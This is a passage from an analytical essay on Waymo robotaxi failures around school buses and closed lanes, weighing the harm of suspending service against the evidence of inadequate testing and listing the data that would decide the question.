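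Taking the cars off the road would also cause harm. If average human drivers instead drove all 50 million miles that the cars cover in a quarter, the earlier benchmarks imply about 155 more injury crashes. That is probably too high, because *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an article by a climate campaigner (Hatlestad, 2026), reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger. If people drove only the other half, there would be about 60 more injury crashes. That is still a substantial number of injuries to accept in response to failures that have so far caused few.

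This argument is strong against a complete ban but much weaker against a restriction aimed at one situation. Suspending service near schools at bus times, or keeping the cars off freeways until they handle closures properly, preserves most of the benefit. The crash rate is also least informative about the roads where California imposed its ban.

### The case that the testing was inadequate

On the opposing reading, a system that keeps failing in one of these situations does not perform adequately across its whole ODD, however low its overall failure rate. School buses, floods, cones and police officers are ordinary enough that a learner driver has to know about them. They are not part of the long tail of surprises that Koopman describes, so a developer cannot excuse them as unforeseeable.

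The repeated failures matter more to this case than the first ones. Any developer will miss something, but a recall is supposed to show that the company has found the cause and verified the repair. Hatlestad concluded about the freeway recall that "the fix didn't hold", and the DMV gave much the same reason for its ban. Waymo's software and operating limits had both changed by then, but its cars were still entering closed lanes.

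The absence of injuries may also depend partly on luck and on other people's caution. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found the cars had disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. It also reports the company's claims of fewer serious crashes. San Francisco's city government now considers the cars good in normal conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and keeps them away from large events.

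The evidence for this reading is stronger for school buses and closed lanes than for the other cases, because both failures recurred after a fix and are easy to stage on a test track. The hand-signal recall rests on one reported collision, and the Santa Monica car may have driven as well as anyone could. The same testing programme presumably helped produce the low injury rate, so the failures do not show that testing was inadequate in general. The programme's weaknesses may lie in particular areas, such as traffic authority, temporary road layouts and events that affect many cars.

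### What data would decide it

The most useful missing figure is the number of times the cars handled each situation correctly. Nineteen violations in Austin would be a terrible record in 200 encounters with stopped buses and a fairly good one in 200,000. NHTSA asked for this figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the software version in each incident and the role of remote assistants.

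| Data | Would suggest that repairs are working | Would suggest inadequate testing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per encounter, by software version and city | The rate falls after a fix and stays low | The rate rises again after updates or expansion |
| Test results from before each failure | Tests included the situation and predicted roughly the observed failure rate | Tests left it out or predicted almost no failures |
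| Speed and distance from people during each failure | Cars slow down and stay well clear of workers and pupils | Cars pass them closely at speed |
| Number and length of stoppages | They become rarer per trip as the fleet grows | They remain common or cluster in emergencies |

Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers around school buses, because the cameras on buses in Austin record every vehicle that passes illegally. If they also counted the vehicles that stopped, they could calculate violation rates for both groups at the same stops. To show with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is below one violation in 1,000 encounters, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, which a large fleet should accumulate quickly during term time.

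Road authorities record when and where they close lanes. An independent analyst could compare these records with the cars' routes to find where the cars responded correctly and where they wrongly entered a closed lane, including any entries the cars did not recognise. Data on stoppages also exist but are not public. Waymo has to report them to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, but Hatlestad writes that the company has redacted where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long.
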